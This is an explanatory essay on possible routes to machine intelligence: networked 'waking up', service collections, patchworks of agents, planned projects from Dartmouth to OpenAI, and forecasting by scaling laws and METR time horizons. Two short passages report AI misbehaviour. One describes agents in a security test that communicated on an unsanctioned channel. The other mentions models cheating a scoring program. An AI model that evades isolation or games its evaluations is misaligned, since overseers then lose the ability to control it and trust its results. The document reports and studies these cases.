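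Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence in 1993, including one in which large computer networks and their users "wake up" together. He thought the Internet was advancing faster than any other project that might lead to this outcome, and he took the anarchy of its growth as evidence of its potential. He pictured it as a huge data processor whose parts included millions of intelligent human agents. If computers also spread into everyday objects, he wrote, it might seem "as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly awakened."

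*Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005) lists an intelligent Internet and a world of tiny linked computers as separate paths. Three years later, Vinge named them in an essay for *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), a special report in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He expected some combination of the essay's five scenarios.

| Scenario | What becomes superhuman |
|---|---|
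| AI | Computers |
| Intelligence amplification | People, through closer links with computers |
| Biomedical | People, through direct improvement of the brain |
| Internet | Humanity together with its networks, computers and databases |
| Digital Gaia | The network of processors embedded in everyday objects |

The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested that the Singularity might happen without anyone noticing. Vinge thought the Internet scenario was the most likely to leave people arguing about whether it had happened, because there might be no explicit evidence of a superhuman player. Digital Gaia would be harder to deny, since the everyday world would become noticeably strange. He expected Digital Gaia's intelligence to be nothing like a human's. Observers would have little to look for in either scenario, because the first might leave no clear evidence and strangeness is hard to measure.

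In notes for a 2010 talk, *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) called Digital Gaia a "clearcut, credible path". He also pointed out that the human side of the Internet scenario can't grow beyond a few billion people, while the machine side can grow much further. By his count, hundreds of thousands of serious researchers were working on the various paths, many without knowing it.

Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes a passage from Vinge's 2008 essay in which he says that a takeoff lasting hours would probably result from intentional research. In his example, a group tries variations on its general theory until one experiment works. By contrast, he associated the unplanned Internet scenario with an arrival that people might never agree on.

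### What "waking up" could mean

At a conference in 2007, Brooks asked Peter Norvig of Google whether the company had noticed any unexpected emergent properties in its network, which Brooks thought was probably the largest in the world. Norvig said it had not. This is weak evidence, because Brooks's account doesn't say what Google's engineers would have had to see for the answer to be yes.

In the same special report, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed measuring consciousness by the information a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate independently. A camera sensor with a million light detectors can record an enormous number of patterns, but it scores zero because no detector affects any other. A network of loosely connected computers would also score low, however much it could do. Tononi acknowledged that researchers could calculate the measure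 only for very simple systems. The measure also concerns experience, whereas the question here is about ability.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a more practical test. A network would pass if it routinely solved many tasks that none of its members could solve alone, across enough subjects to count as general intelligence.

The test can miss a general intelligence made up of specialized programs. Suppose a hundred programs each do a different hundredth of all intellectual tasks, and a switchboard sends every task to the right program. Each task the group does could be done by one of its members, but its customers have access to a general intelligence. A fair test would therefore also compare the group's range with that of its most versatile member. In practice, a group with a wider range than any of its members would also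 tend to do things none of them could do alone, because most real jobs need several skills.

The test can also be too easy to pass. A thousand typists can copy out a library in a month and one typist can't, but that doesn't make the thousand more intelligent. A fair test gives the single member as much total working time, or as much compute, as the group. Human organisations pass even then, since they can build a Boeing 747, which no one person fully understands. Any network that includes enough human experts therefore passes too. Tomašev and colleagues accept that human help can make the idea trivial. They would still count a network as intelligent, in a weaker sense, if it set the objectives and coordinated the work itself, and used people only for narrow, specialised or physical tasks.

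### General ability as a collection of services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had already given the idea a technical form. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that researchers should stop picturing advanced AI as a mind and consider what AI systems do, which is to provide services such as translation and image recognition. His slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), summarize the argument. Research and development consists of tasks, and AI systems can automate tasks, including those of AI research, so the technology will increasingly improve itself. The result is a range of services that covers whatever people want done, including developing new services.

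Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together, and each service as a tile that covers part of it. If a task falls between tiles, a slower system that uses more resources trains a new service to cover it. If that system fails, another that uses still more resources does the necessary AI research. Drexler regards the whole set of services as general artificial intelligence, although no tile has to be large and no single agent is in charge.

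Someone, or some program, has to find the right service for each task. Drexler suggests describing every task and service with a list of numbers, a and b, and comparing them by the quantity (a · b)/(|a||b|), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose the first number stands for language and the second for law. Translating a contract might be (0.9, 0.4), a translation service (1, 0) and a contract-checking service (0.2, 1). The task goes to the translator because it scores 0.91 with the translator and 0.58 with the checker. Real systems use up to thousands of numbers, which they learn from data. Drexler cites a method that finds the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million candidates in milliseconds. How well the nearest service does the job depends on how well the numbers have been trained to predict performance.

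This would be only partly a by-product. A company can sell translation or image recognition without wanting to create machine intelligence. But the collection becomes general through the service that builds other services, and somebody would have to choose to take on the large task of automating AI research. Drexler also expected this to happen gradually, with people supplying the fundamental ideas for some time. He recommended watching the automation of AI research as a leading indicator, so he thought outsiders could see the change coming, even if it then moved surprisingly fast.

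The month after Drexler's workshop, OpenAI announced GPT-2. Since then, single general models have taken over much of the work he would have assigned to separate services, such as translating, summarising and programming. Companies still adapt these models to particular roles, so his description of AI as services holds up fairly well, but the services are much broader than his account required, and many of them rely on the same few models.

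### A patchwork of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose that general intelligence may first appear in a network of AI agents (models that use tools to work through a task), none of which is generally intelligent. They call this a patchwork AGI. In their example, one agent has to produce a financial report. It sends a second agent to find news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and income figures, a fourth writes code to analyse the trends, and the first assembles the results.

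The example shows how delegation works, but it doesn't show that a group can do more than the best single model could, because one current model with the right tools can search, read documents and run code. The argument depends more on cost. A leading model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses use cheaper ones that are good enough, and specialized models multiply to meet the demand. Tomašev and colleagues expect progress to come largely from better ways to distribute work among these models. On this view, AGI is "a state of affairs" in an economy of agents, and people mostly direct and check the work.

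They set aside projects that deliberately assemble a general intelligence from modules, because the developers could build in safeguards. The unplanned version worries them more, since people might not recognise it at once. Skills could accumulate slowly in the network, or somebody could introduce a program much better at choosing agents and tools for each task. That program would release unused capability spread over thousands of products, and the products' makers might know nothing about it. The program's author would at least know that it worked well.

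Tomašev and colleagues don't measure whether this is happening, but they suggest measuring the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents complete, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether agents form stable clusters that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

### What a group needs

Agents must be able to find and communicate with one another. Companies have published common standards for this, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves.

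Agents can also communicate in ways that nobody intended. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI security test that July had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned channel. This is evidence of unplanned coordination, but the number of messages does not show whether the agents could do anything together that one of them could not do alone.

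A group also has to save more time by dividing the work than it loses to coordination. Suppose one agent would take one day to do a job, and a fraction s of the job has to be done in sequence. If n agents share the rest, and each extra agent adds c days of coordination, the job takes s + (1 − s)/n + c(n − 1) days. With s at 0.1 and c at 0.001, the best number of agents is 30, and they finish about six times as fast as one. A group of 1,200 would take 1.3 days, longer than one agent working alone. If c fell to a millionth, the best number would be about 950, and they would finish nearly ten times as fast as one agent, close to the tenfold limit set by the sequential part.

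Tomašev and colleagues make a similar point about the whole economy. If agents remain hard to deploy, the network will stay sparse and a patchwork AGI will be delayed, but easy, standard connections could make the network grow very quickly. They expect AI to follow electricity and information technology, whose adopters spent heavily on reorganisation before they saw large gains. They also think agents have advantages over human staff, because agents exchange information faster and one coordinator can deal with every member directly, without layers of managers.

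Errors also pass from one agent to the next. If the third agent in the financial example misreads the revenue, the fourth can analyse the wrong figure perfectly and the first will put it in the report. As in the 20-step task, even a small chance of error at each step makes the whole job much less likely to come out right.

The usual remedy is to have several agents do the same work and compare answers. If three agents are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 90 per cent of the time. But agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that 15 of the 20 percentage points of error come from questions that every copy gets wrong. The majority of three is then right 84 per cent of the time, and adding more copies cannot raise this above 85. Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage that agents may be copies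 of one model, since copies are less likely to pursue conflicting aims. But copies are also poor at correcting one another, which weakens the division of labour on which a patchwork depends.

### Groups against the best single agent

The measured results are mixed. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which one Claude Opus 4 agent divided a question among several agents running a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. On the company's internal test, the group outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent. It did best on questions that split into independent searches, such as finding the board members of many companies. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents typically used about four times as many. Some of the gain therefore came from doing more work, and a single agent allowed to use more tokens might have matched that part.

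*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) controlled for this by giving single agents and groups the same tools and token budgets. It compared 180 combinations of model, task and arrangement of agents on four benchmarks. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a group with a central coordinator did 80.9 per cent better than one agent. On tasks with a long sequence of dependent steps, every kind of group did 39 to 70 per cent worse than one agent. Agents that worked separately, without checking one another, amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold under a coordinator.

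Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents helped little, or did harm, once a single agent could complete more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. If that holds generally, there is less reason to form a group as the best model improves, and a network is unlikely to stay far ahead of its strongest member. However, the threshold comes from four benchmarks and models from 2025, and groups could still help on tasks that the best single agent usually fails. A network would have to succeed on those tasks to reach general intelligence before a single agent does.

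## The case for a planned project

The simplest reason to expect machine intelligence to come from a planned project is that people are trying to build it and are deliberately spending very large sums to do so. For most of the history of AI, though, the evidence seemed to count against this view, because projects that announced this goal kept failing to reach it.

### The Dartmouth summer

In August 1955 the Dartmouth mathematician John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for ten men to work on artificial intelligence for two months in the summer. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) contains the earliest known use of the term "artificial intelligence".

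They started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these by the end of the summer. McCarthy hoped for more. Judith Hertog, in the *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine*, quotes his hope of having a model of a thinking machine nearly ready to program by the summer of 1956.

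The foundation gave them about half of what they asked for. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), McCarthy recalled that the money came so late that most people had already made plans for the summer. Some invitees never came, and almost all the rest stayed only briefly. There was "no real joint work", and nobody wrote a report. In *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006), McCarthy mainly blamed the participants' attachment to their own research, and wrote that his hope for a breakthrough towards human-level AI "was not realized".

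Some useful work did follow. Minsky suggested that a program could use diagrams to decide which geometrical statements were worth trying to prove, and a physicist at IBM had a working geometry program by 1959. McCarthy borrowed a way of storing information in lists from Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, and used it in Lisp, which became the standard programming language of American AI research. But McCarthy thought the main result of the summer was the idea of AI as a branch of science, which inspired many people to pursue it in their own ways.

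*In the beginning, Dartmouth created the AI and the hype*, a forum post about the proposal, makes a good case that a reasonable reader in 1955 would have thought AI was imminent, though the plan looks naive now. The four men were brilliant and had identified many of the right problems. Their worst mistake may have been about hardware. They granted that their computers might be too slow and small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was that nobody could write programs that took full advantage of the machines.

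The IBM 704, one of the most powerful computers of 1956, did about 12,000 additions a second. Training the larger of the transformers that Google built for translation in 2017 took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which would have taken a 704 some 60 million years. There may be an undiscovered route to intelligence that needs far less computation. But nobody in 1956, however good their plan, could have used the method that has produced the most general programs so far.

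The optimism outlasted the summer. The roboticist Hans Moravec claimed that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade, according to Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*

### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's government made a much larger attempt with the Fifth Generation computer project, which it announced in October 1981 and planned to fund with about $450 million over ten years. Creative Computing (1984), an American magazine, described the goal as intelligent computers that would converse with people in ordinary language. The Los Angeles Times' *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* (1989) compared the project's scale to that of the American programme to land a man on the moon.

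ICOT, the institute that ran the project, described a narrower goal in its *Aim of the Project*. It wanted to combine knowledge processing with parallel processing, in which many processors work at once, and to base both on logic programming. In logic programming, a programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer draws conclusions from them. Given the rule that every whale is a mammal and the fact that Moby is a whale, the computer concludes that Moby is a mammal.

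McCarthy doubted the larger goal from the start. His *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) covers a book that urged the United States to answer Japan with an organised effort of its own. He thought parallel machines for logic were straightforward engineering and would almost certainly work, but that common sense required scientific discoveries that "cannot be scheduled in advance". When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, he learned that no one was.

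His prediction was accurate. When ICOT showed its machine to American scientists in 1989, it had 16 processors. The engineers said they had built another with 64, but they had originally promised 1,000. The machine did not talk, and the project's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, told reporters that understanding language was no longer the main goal. By the time the project ended in 1992, it had cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). The trade publication Tech Monitor reported that most of the participating companies had built only one-off prototypes and put none into production. A *New York Times* story from June 1992, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, explained that the computer industry had gone in a different direction. The reporter thought that Japan's ability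 to stick to a long-term plan, usually one of its strengths, had become a liability.

Other experts judged the project a success. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, wrote that it had met its target of 100 million logical inferences a second and shown that a single logical language could be used for both the machine and its software. He called the science an outstanding success and the economic effect so far "probably close to zero". Bibel had shared Fuchi's vision since 1979 and admitted that he might be biased. Shapiro (1992), who had written about the project's aims ten years earlier, also thought it had achieved them, though with less influence abroad than he had hoped. Whether the project failed therefore depends on which aim it is judged by, because the engineers built roughly the logic machine they had planned, but nobody on the project had a method for making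 it think.

### Cyc

American companies responded to the Japanese announcement by forming a research consortium in Austin, Texas, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. Douglas Lenat left Stanford for it in 1984 to start Cyc, a project that ran for about forty years. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) wanted to fix the brittleness of AI programs, which tended to fail on problems their builders had not foreseen. They expected to spend a decade giving a program the common sense it lacked.

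Lenat (1995) explained that people never write down the most basic facts, because everyone already knows them. You have to be awake to eat. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Lenat's staff entered such statements by hand in a logical language. He expected that from the mid-1990s Cyc would have enough knowledge to start learning for itself by reading.

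In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) puts the total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Lenat was about right on the labour, and Cyc ended up with 120 times his lower figure for rules, but the breakthrough he kept predicting never came. In 2016 he told MIT Technology Review (*An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*) that most of what remained to add concerned particular fields, such as finance. Liu found no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence, though he noted that the company's secrecy made matters worse.

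Lenat was right that a general program needs a vast stock of everyday knowledge, but wrong about how a program could get it. Language models have since picked up a good deal of common sense as a by-product of next-word prediction, even though ordinary writing rarely states such facts.

### Why these failures counted against planning

McCarthy's review contains the clearest version of the lesson many people drew. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wanted an American project to match Japan's. McCarthy replied that it could not resemble the Apollo programme, whose managers had a precise plan from the beginning and did not depend on new science. They pushed every activity in the plan and cut everything else. He thought managing AI research this way would be disastrous, because nobody can predict which research will matter. He pointed out that the integrated circuits of 1983 descended from an approach the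 government had refused to support in 1960. He wanted researchers to propose their own goals and funders to choose among them.

McCarthy had made the same point as a joke in 1978. Guillén Torres's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* quotes him saying that AI needed 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and the funding of 0.3 Manhattan Projects. By Katja Grace's estimate of the bomb's cost, that funding would be about $7 billion in 2018 prices. He evidently thought AI lacked scientific genius more than money.

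The record of planned projects is weaker evidence against planning than it seems, because nobody reached machine intelligence without a plan in those years either. The failures of organised projects are also easier to see, because those projects had a stated target to miss. The two largest, ICOT's and Lenat's, made the mistake of choosing logic at the start and keeping to it, in Lenat's case for the rest of his life. Planning doesn't require this, since a project can keep the same aim for decades and change its method every few years.

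### Companies that aim at general intelligence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the mission of solving intelligence, and Google bought the company in 2014. OpenAI's founders announced their organisation in December 2015 in *Introducing OpenAI*. They wrote that AI would in the extreme case match people at virtually every intellectual task, and that donors had committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. OpenAI's 2018 charter made AGI the organisation's explicit goal and defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

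These companies began as small research groups, and a sceptic in 2015 could have compared them to the Dartmouth summer. They now differ from it in the size of their experiments. Google trained PaLM with about 110,000 times as much compute as it had used for its best translation transformer five years earlier. The eight GPUs that trained the transformer in half a week would have needed about a thousand years to train PaLM. Training a model of that size has to be planned, because somebody has to reserve the computers months ahead and justify the cost.

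*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports the capital spending that the four companies planned after their first-quarter results. The $725 billion total is 77 per cent more than the previous year's $410 billion, and more than twenty times the cost of the Manhattan Project after adjusting for inflation. The money covers data centres of every kind, and much of their capacity will serve paying customers, so it is not the budget of a project to build machine intelligence. Most of the spending would stop if those customers left.

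Vinge was right that commerce would pay for the hardware whether or not its buyers wanted machine intelligence. But the computers needed for the largest training runs belong to a few companies, several of which say they are trying to build AGI. If machine intelligence requires a training run at least as large as today's largest, hardly anyone else can build it. If it requires a clever idea and modest hardware, these companies' spending is much weaker evidence for a planned project, and an unknown group could still get there first.

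### Dated goals

OpenAI has gone further than any of the earlier projects in setting dates for its aims. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he added that it might totally fail. On 6 September 2026 the company announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first goal. By its definition, the intern works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and people still set the research priorities. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

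Anthropic published a comparable figure the same month, reporting that its Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work that the models led.

The companies produced all of these figures themselves. OpenAI chose the definition of an intern, measured its own system against it and announced the result, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Both companies also sell the products that such figures help to sell. Outsiders can't check how a rater decided that Claude had led a task, and a small change in the criteria could change the figure a lot.

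Even taken at face value, 26 per cent is far from machines designing their successors alone. If Claude did its share of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The share rose from under 1 per cent in six months, and if that rise continues, it matters more than the current level.

Good's intelligence explosion begins when a machine can do the work of the people who design machines. OpenAI has named a month by which it intends to have such a machine, or something close to it. If the company succeeds on time, the machine will have come from a planned project.

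### Proposals for a state project

Since 2024 several writers have argued that governments should take over AGI development, on the model of the Manhattan Project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that the American government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could protect the technology from foreign spies or handle the consequences of building it. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to race to AGI. It asked Congress to let the government sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

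The best-known reply was *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that other countries would try to stop any country that sought a decisive advantage. A rival could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (December 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson were more concerned with the domestic effects of success. They thought that merging the leading efforts would put too much power in too few hands, and doubted that it would reliably slow the race.

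McCarthy's objection to an Apollo-style project applies to these proposals too, though less strongly than it did in 1983. Scaling laws give planners a better guide than ICOT had, but they do not predict how much compute will produce a machine that can do a scientist's job, or whether any amount will. A government could copy the bomb project's spending and secrecy, but no one can calculate what machine intelligence will require the way Fermi's team could calculate when its pile would start a chain reaction.

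In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, and compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Its purpose is to apply AI to scientific research, so it is not the project that Aschenbrenner or the commission had in mind.

### Goals that mislead

A more fundamental objection is that aiming at an ambitious goal may be a bad way to reach it. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, two computer scientists then at the University of Central Florida, produced the best-known evidence in experiments with simulated robots in mazes.

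In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) used an evolutionary algorithm to find neural networks that could steer a robot through a maze. The algorithm started with simple networks and let each one steer for a fixed time. It then scored the networks, copied the best ones with small random changes, and repeated the process for up to 250,000 trials. In one version, a network's score was b − d, where d is the robot's final distance from the goal and b is a constant that keeps the score positive.

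In the other version, the goal played no part in the score. The program recorded where earlier robots had ended up and rewarded a network when its robot ended somewhere new. The novelty of a final position x was its average distance to the k nearest recorded positions μᵢ, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ). A robot scored almost nothing if it finished where dozens had finished before, but scored well if it finished in an empty corner, even one far from the goal. As a check, Lehman and Stanley also ran a version that chose networks at random.

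| Maze | Rewarding novelty | Rewarding closeness to the goal | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

On the medium maze, searching for novelty took about a third as many trials as searching for the goal. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than choosing at random.

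The hard maze has dead ends that run close to the goal. Suppose one robot drives into a dead end and stops 10 units from the goal, on the wrong side of a wall. Another has learned the first half of the correct route, which leads away from the goal, and stops 60 units from it. The first scores b − 10 and the second b − 60, so the program breeds from the first and discards the second, even though the second was on the correct route. Lehman and Stanley call such a goal deceptive. Their everyday example is the woven finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart and loosens when you push them together.

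*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) extends this to ambitious goals in general, claiming that most of them "do not illuminate a path to themselves". The history of language models partly supports this claim. Someone who wanted machine intelligence in 2005 and funded only work that looked close to it would probably not have paid for better video-game graphics or French translation.

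But with two of the outer walls removed, the search for novelty solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, because the robots could wander off into empty space, where every new spot counted as novel. Searching for novelty works when there are few new things to try and we can learn something from most of them, but there are countless ways to build a new kind of program, and almost all of them are useless. Each trial in the maze was also nearly free, whereas a company can't afford 250,000 training runs on the scale of PaLM, so it has to choose which ideas to try.

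It also matters whether the goal is deceptive at the stage a project has reached. Developers of language models score a network by its error in predicting text, not by its closeness to machine intelligence, and for several years larger models with lower error have also been more capable at most things. If that continues, rewarding improvement will work much as it did in the medium maze. If current methods instead lead to a dead end near the goal, the companies would follow them into it, with more money to keep going than anyone has ever had.

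### One project or many contributors

Even people who agree that machine intelligence will come from deliberate work disagree about how many organisations it will take. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in 2008, and their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected a single project to pull far ahead of the rest of the world once its program could improve itself. Hanson expected advances to come from many contributors and to spread among them.

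Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to secretly build tools that help it build better tools, until it can take over most industries. He thought the closest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers in this way. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, linked text, email and video conferencing to an audience of about a thousand. Yet the team never became extraordinarily productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ideas, and that these insights usually build up among a large community of makers and users.

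Yudkowsky answered that the cases differ in how quickly a competitor can feed its output back into its own work. Engelbart's tools made his staff a little better at their work but did not change their brains. A program that improves its own intelligence changes the thing that does the improving. He thought this also explained why humans came to dominate other animals.

Hanson argued that a leader gets further ahead when a product depends on a few crucial choices, and less far ahead when competitors can learn about one another's work. Both conditions hold in AI today. Only a few companies can pay for the largest training runs, which favours a small number of winners, but none of them has kept a lead for long. The record on ARC-AGI-3 passed between Anthropic and OpenAI three times from June to September 2026. That looks more like Hanson's view, though it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who was describing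 what happens after a program can do its designers' work. No program can do that yet.

In a later post Hanson praised Cyc because he too thought that intelligence consists mostly of accumulated knowledge. Cyc's failure counts against its method. The success of models trained on millions of people's writing fits his emphasis on many contributors fairly well, though a single company can own the finished model.

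The number of leading projects affects who is surprised. If one project gets far ahead in secret, its builders may be the only people who expect the result. If several rivals stay within months of one another, each can judge from its own models what the others are about to achieve, and so can anyone who buys access to those models.

### What a plan settles

People planning a project set a goal and can also estimate how much work it will take, sometimes quite precisely, as Lenat did when he estimated 2,000 person-years. Companies that know how much compute they will have in two years can also give a rough date, as OpenAI has done.

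The method is much harder to choose in advance. In its first years OpenAI put much of its effort into programs that learned to play video games, especially *Dota 2*, and into teaching a robot hand to handle objects. The work that led to its language models was at first a small part of its research, and the transformer came from Google. DeepMind was best known for programs that played Atari games and Go before it, too, turned to language models. Both companies reached their present position because they were willing to drop their original plans. ICOT, which had ten years and a similar ambition, kept to the approach it chose in 1982.

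A plan also does not determine when machine intelligence will arrive. OpenAI's founders wrote in 2015 that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. Ten years later Altman named a month for an automated researcher, but the company will decide what counts as one. The abilities that would justify saying it has built one will come out of particular training runs, as Mythos Preview's skill at hacking did.

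## What trend extrapolation can foresee

OpenAI has named a month by which it hopes to have an automated researcher, but the philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* that nobody can predict what researchers will discover. He was arguing against theories, such as Marxism, that claim to predict the course of history. The version of his argument in Mises Wire, an American economics magazine, has three steps.

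1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument for the second step is that predicting a discovery in detail requires making it. Suppose someone in 2026 describes an idea in full and predicts that researchers will first have it in 2036. That person already has the idea in 2026, so the prediction is false.

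This rules out only predictions detailed enough to contain the discovery. Szilard, for example, had the idea of a chain reaction years before anyone knew which element would sustain one. People can also forecast a total without knowing what will make it up. A patent office estimates how many applications it will receive next year to decide how many examiners to hire, without foreseeing any of the inventions.

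Forecasts of a total work best when it is the sum of many small contributions, because no single one matters much. If machine intelligence depends on a few missing ideas, as Sandberg suspected, Popper's argument still mostly applies, since it's hard to count missing ideas without knowing what they are. So a forecaster who extends a trend in AI is assuming that progress depends more on many small contributions, as the patent office's total does, than on a few ideas.

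### Compute and loss

Training compute is the easiest such total to forecast, because companies order chips and reserve electricity long before a training run starts. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train leading models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010.

Training compute can't keep growing 4.5-fold a year indefinitely if the leading AI supercomputers grow only about 2.5-fold a year, as Pilz and colleagues estimate. Developers would have to make up the remaining factor of 1.8 each year by running their computers for longer or combining several sites. Over five years that factor compounds to about 19, which would turn a three-month run into one of nearly five years if developers relied on longer runs alone. A forecaster can therefore see well in advance that the trend has to slow unless companies build bigger machines faster or link more of them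 together.

Scaling laws turn a forecast of compute into a forecast of a model's loss. A common form is L = L₀ + (C/c)^(−β), where C is the training compute and L₀ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text can't be predicted perfectly. Developers find L₀, c and β by fitting the formula to small training runs.

Suppose three small training runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, have losses of 3.33, 3.00 and 2.75. The second drop, 0.25, is about three-quarters of the first, 0.33. If that ratio holds, the next two drops should be about 0.19 and 0.14, which puts the loss at 2.42 for a run with a hundred times the compute of the largest one so far. Here the exponent β is 0.125 and the limit L₀ is 2, and halving the gap between the loss and L₀ takes 256 times as much compute.

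Trend extrapolation can forecast a language model's loss, which measures its error in predicting the next word. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast GPT-4's final loss from models that used no more than a ten-thousandth of its compute. But developers cannot tell from the loss which abilities a model will have. The method also covers only training by prediction, and developers now get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning, which has no next-word loss to extrapolate.

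### Measuring AI in human working time

METR instead measured abilities directly, in a unit that people understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is measured by how long skilled humans take. METR describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models.

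1. METR assembles over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the result.
2. Skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take one, two and four hours, that is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses estimates.
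3. Each model attempts each task six times, with tools and a limit on time and output. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring program.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 1 to near 0 as tasks get longer. One way to write it is p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k), where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and k sets how steeply the curve falls.
5. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon.

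For example, if k is 1 and the horizon is 16 hours, a model would complete 80 per cent of 4-hour tasks, 50 per cent of 16-hour tasks and 25 per cent of 48-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI agent works on it. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A model also doesn't have an even chance on every task at its horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and was inconsistent on the rest. The contractors also start each task without prior context. METR compares them to a new hire, who might need two hours for something that an experienced colleague does much faster.

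METR (2026) wrote in a note on the method's limitations that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98 per cent, so an employer can't hand over every job shorter than a model's horizon.

### A test of the trend

On a chart with a logarithmic scale for the horizon, the best models since 2019 have lain roughly on a straight line, so the horizon has doubled at roughly regular intervals. If the horizon is h₀ now and keeps doubling every T days, it will be h₀ × 2^(d/T) after d days. The 2025 paper estimated T at about seven months since 2019 and noted that the trend might have sped up since 2024.

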